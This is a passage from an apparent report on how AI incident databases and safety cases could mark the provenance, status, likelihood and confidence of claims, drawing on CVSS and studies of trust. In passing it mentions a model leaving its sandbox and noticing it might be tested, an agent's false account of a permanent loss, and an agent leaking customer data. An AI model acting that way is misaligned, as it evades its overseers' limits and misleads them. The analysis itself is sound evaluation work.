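They might also count one origin instead of two, because Masad had seen Lemkin's post before he replied. This choice hardly affects the likelihood, because a company rarely admits to such a failure without good reason. Other claims in the same story need their own marks. "The loss was permanent" is marked "contradicted". "The agent panicked" has one origin, the agent's own text, and deserves low confidence.

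For the ARC-AGI-3 claim, the number of origins depends on how ARC Prize verified the score. If its staff ran the model themselves, they are a separate origin from OpenAI. If they checked OpenAI's records, ARC Prize and OpenAI both rely on the same run. The raters could also disagree about whether to mark the claim at all if it omits the words "on an adapted set-up", since the model scored much lower on the standard one.

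The low-risk claim leaves the most room for disagreement. One rater could reasonably choose "moderate" because the model left its sandbox much less often than an earlier model did, while another could choose "low" because the model nearly always considered that it might be in a test. In the earlier example of a safety argument that might be wrong, a reader who was 90 per cent confident in the argument got a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. A reader who was 70 per cent confident would get 3 in 1,000 from the same figures. Neither has made a mistake, so the reason given for a confidence level is more useful than the level itself.

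### Which marks a large database can afford

A database with thousands of records can use four of the seven marks: first origin, independent origins, status and last review. An editor already has to find out most of this to write a record. For independent origins, the choices "one", "two or more" and "not checked" would be enough.

Likelihood, confidence and what would change the judgement each need a written argument, so they suit a system card, a safety case or a full investigation of one incident. Atherton and McGregor ask editors of the AI Incident Database to keep a description to about 500 characters and to finish with a 60-second check. An editor with that little time would be guessing at a probability. The number would also add little, because nearly all events admitted to the database would be rated "almost certain".

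The AI Incident Database already includes some optional marks. One of its classification schemes, which sorts incidents by the system's goal, its method and the technical cause of failure, labels each classification "known" or "potential". Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the database's several classification schemes to all of its records.

### Raters with the same instructions

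Written definitions don't guarantee that two people will choose the same mark. Alexandru Marcoci and two colleagues tested this for Directive 203 in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*. They gave 41 postgraduate students eight criteria based on the directive and about half an hour to study them. The students then rated 27 analytic reports from "poor" to "excellent" on each criterion, with three students to a report. Agreement on the total scores was 0.29, where 1 means perfect consistency.

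The researchers then recruited 36 other students, who first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three agreeing on ratings for a practice report. Agreement rose to 0.61, and the students' ratings also came closer to those of experts. The true benefit of practice may be smaller. The 0.61 comes from only ten reports, with a 95 per cent interval from below zero to 0.89. The researchers had also chosen the reports on which the first group agreed least, and unusually low results tend to rise on a repeat test even without training.

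Practice helped the students agree on how well a report expressed uncertainty, but they still disagreed substantially about how well it described its sources. People may also disagree about the first mark in the scheme, although describing a source is a different task from grading somebody else's description. Practice had a negligible effect on the reliability of one person's ratings. Marcoci and colleagues concluded that one analyst should not assess a report alone, so a database that followed their advice would need at least two people for each record.

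One person may not even choose the same mark twice. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and security teams use it to decide what to fix first. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023). Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68 per cent changed at least one severity rating. Each person rated only four flaws, so this could happen if about one rating in four changed.

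Thirty per cent of the users had never read the documentation, which fits the experiments in which few readers opened a linked table of definitions. Although 85 per cent considered CVSS inconsistent, 80 per cent found it useful. A rough rating can help pick out the worst flaws from thousands, but it is poor evidence for ranking two similar ones. The same caution applies when different editors mark one incident "moderate" and another "low".

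### The confidence field that CVSS dropped

CVSS used to have an optional "Report Confidence" field, much like the confidence mark proposed here, that recorded how sure people were that a flaw existed and that its technical details were right. *Report Confidence*, a page by CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, lists the three levels as "unknown", "reasonable" and "confirmed". A flaw counted as confirmed if, for example, the software's maker had acknowledged it.

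FIRST, the non-profit organisation that manages CVSS, retired the field in version 4.0. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) says only that the field's value was "usually C", for confirmed. *All you need is exploit maturity* (2023), a commentary by the security company Finite State, explains that raters almost always chose the same value, so the field was unremarkable.

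The army officers who graded most of their reports B2 produced the same result. With CVSS, this is probably because people seldom score a flaw before the vendor has acknowledged it or somebody has reproduced it. AI incident records usually begin earlier, with a news story or a complaint, so a status field would vary more at first, but nearly every record could end up at "alleged" if nobody goes back to update it. Database managers should check the distribution of values after a few hundred records, and redesign or drop any mark that has the same value in more than nine out of ten.

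A mark that rarely varies may still be worth keeping, because the exceptions may be the records that matter most. For example, a security team can waste days on a reported flaw that does not exist. Editors could save effort by marking only the exceptions, such as "unconfirmed" records, but this works only if readers know what a missing mark means.

### What readers assume when there is no mark

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, tested how readers interpret a missing evidence-quality label. They showed 1,191 Americans a graphic about how much eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Some versions had a label rating the quality of the evidence "high", some had one rating it "low", and some had no label. Participants then rated how much they trusted the information on a scale from 1 to 7.

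| Label | Average trust |
|---|---|
| High quality | 4.68 |
| No label | 4.48 |
| Low quality | 4.07 |

The difference between "high" and no label could easily be due to chance, but the difference between "low" and no label was statistically significant. People therefore treated unlabelled evidence much as if it were labelled "high". The effects were small and concerned one health measure, so they may not carry over exactly to AI incidents. Even so, marking only the weak records would make all the others look stronger, including those nobody had checked.

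Every record should therefore have a value, even if it is "not assessed". Similarly, CVSS 4.0 assumes the worst case when a rater leaves out information about current threats, and FIRST asks people to label such a score "CVSS-B" to show that it uses only the basic information. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers treat "not assessed" more cautiously than a blank, but a database's operators could easily do so by showing the two versions to different visitors.

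Editors may worry that showing doubt will reduce readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that this depends on how the doubt is expressed. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing a number, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read instead that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

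| Version | Trust in the number (1 to 7) | Trust in the writers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to trust in the number or its source, and the vague warning reduced both. In a second experiment, the warning again reduced trust in the number, but it did not reduce trust in the source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a figure for COVID-19 hospital admissions. The range slightly reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source, while the vague warning reduced both.

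These results support putting a range beside the likelihood word instead of adding a general caution. They are less informative about the confidence mark, because a range shows uncertainty in the number itself and a confidence level describes the evidence behind it. The best comparison for that mark is the "low quality" label, which did reduce trust. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports parallel trials of such information in Norway and the United States. One format made the information seem less trustworthy to Norwegians, but the effects in the American trial were smaller and not statistically significant.

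Readers ought to trust a claim less when the evidence for it is weak, so a fall in trust isn't necessarily harmful. An editor who hides the weakness to keep their trust is misleading them. A mark would do harm if it lowered trust in weak and strong claims equally, or made readers distrust the editor who had been open with them.

### Incentives to misuse the marks

A writer can avoid being wrong by choosing cautious marks. An analyst who is almost sure that an incident happened may write "likely (55–80%)", because nobody will complain if the claim turns out to be true and the analyst has an excuse if it does not. Scoring the numbers penalises this excess caution. If claims marked at 60 per cent turn out to be true 95 per cent of the time, their average Brier penalty is 0.17, whereas marking them at 95 per cent would have given about 0.05. Scoring discourages this only if somebody calculates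 the score and the analyst cares about the result.

A writer may also make a range too narrow. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports that people may receive advice better when it comes with a narrow range than with a wide one. A developer that wants its risk estimate to look competent therefore has a reason to understate the uncertainty. If the developer gives many ranges, readers can detect this by counting how often the outcome falls outside them, but they can't detect it from a single range in one safety case.

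People who did not write the mark can misuse it too. Kerr and colleagues note the concern that sceptics and political opponents will use a statement of uncertainty to cast doubt on the information. Suppose a database lists a report that a company's AI agent leaked customers' messages, and marks it "low confidence" because only one customer has come forward. The company could tell journalists that even the database's maintainers doubt the story. That would quote the mark accurately but misrepresent its meaning.

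Confidence may also be low because the company has not released logs that could settle the matter. The entry should therefore read: *Low confidence, because one customer has reported the leak and the company has not released its logs. The logs would show whether other customers were affected.* Someone can still mislead readers by quoting only the first two words, just as headlines misled them by leaving out the CIA's "low confidence" on COVID-19. But a journalist who looks up the entry will know to ask the company for its logs.

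The same wording could be unfair to a company that has a good reason to withhold its logs, such as protecting its customers' privacy. To avoid this, an editor can add the company's reason or record that an outside evaluator has seen the logs, as STREAM allows when test details are secret.

### Old marks and editors' time

Marks go out of date unless somebody revises them. *SecScore* (2024), a proposal for improving CVSS, points out that the parts of the score meant to change over time are updated only when experts re-evaluate the flaw, though attackers may have become more capable in the meantime. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rates the fixed characteristics of each flaw and leaves its users to rate the changing ones.

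The same pattern would probably appear in an incident database, because a claim's origin seldom changes but its status may change when a company answers or a court rules. The easiest time to review a record is when an editor attaches a new report to it, since the editor already has it open. A reader who sees "admitted, last reviewed in July 2025" knows to search for later news, although a review date doesn't keep the record accurate. The date should change only when somebody has looked at the sources again, not when an editor corrects a spelling mistake.

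Wunder and colleagues found that a CVSS assessment takes about five minutes on average. If marking a record took as long, one person would need about 133 hours for 1,600 records, and two people working separately would need 267 hours between them, nearly seven working weeks. They would then have to repeat some of the work for reviews.

Volunteer experts may give even less. For CVSS 4.0, FIRST reduced about 15 million possible combinations of ratings to 270 groups, partly so that volunteers could compare them in the time they had. It then asked its working group of more than 30 people to mark the boundaries between severity levels, and five did.

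Editors could therefore mark new records first and label old ones "not assessed". Atherton and McGregor take a similar approach to a field that names the AI systems involved. Editors who update an old record don't have to research that field, but may fill it in when the information is easy to find or during a planned audit. Editors could audit the most consulted records first, which would help more readers than going in numerical order.

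### How to score the scheme

The marks are useful only if they separate claims that hold up from claims that do not. A database could test its status mark by drawing a random sample of records a year after editors marked them and checking each central claim against the best source then available. If checkers correct "admitted" claims as often as "alleged" ones, the distinction is not useful.

The sample has to be random because reporters return to famous incidents and find the errors, while a false story about an obscure company may never be checked again. Counting only the corrections reporters happen to make would make neglected records seem the most accurate. The checkers should also not see the original mark, and the database has to keep contradicted records, since deleting them would remove the scheme's worst failures from the count.

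Such a test needs many records because, as Wang and colleagues found, few central claims turn out to be false. Editors would need nearly 600 records with each status to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5 per cent and 2 per cent. Errors in details such as dates and numbers are much more common, so editors could get useful results on those sooner.

Editors can check likelihood marks for calibration, and confidence marks by how far estimates move when new evidence arrives. If two analysts both start at 70 per cent, and a new investigation moves the high-confidence estimate to 40 and the low-confidence estimate to 68, the confidence levels were misleading in that case. Over many cases, high-confidence estimates should move less on average.

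A claim that a model poses low risk can rarely be scored this way, because disasters are rare and a year without one is weak evidence. But the claims that support it can be scored. A developer could predict, for example, how often its model will use files outside its permitted area during the first three months of ordinary use, and publish the actual rate afterwards. If ten such high-confidence predictions turn out badly wrong, readers will have good reason to doubt the developer's next claim of low risk.
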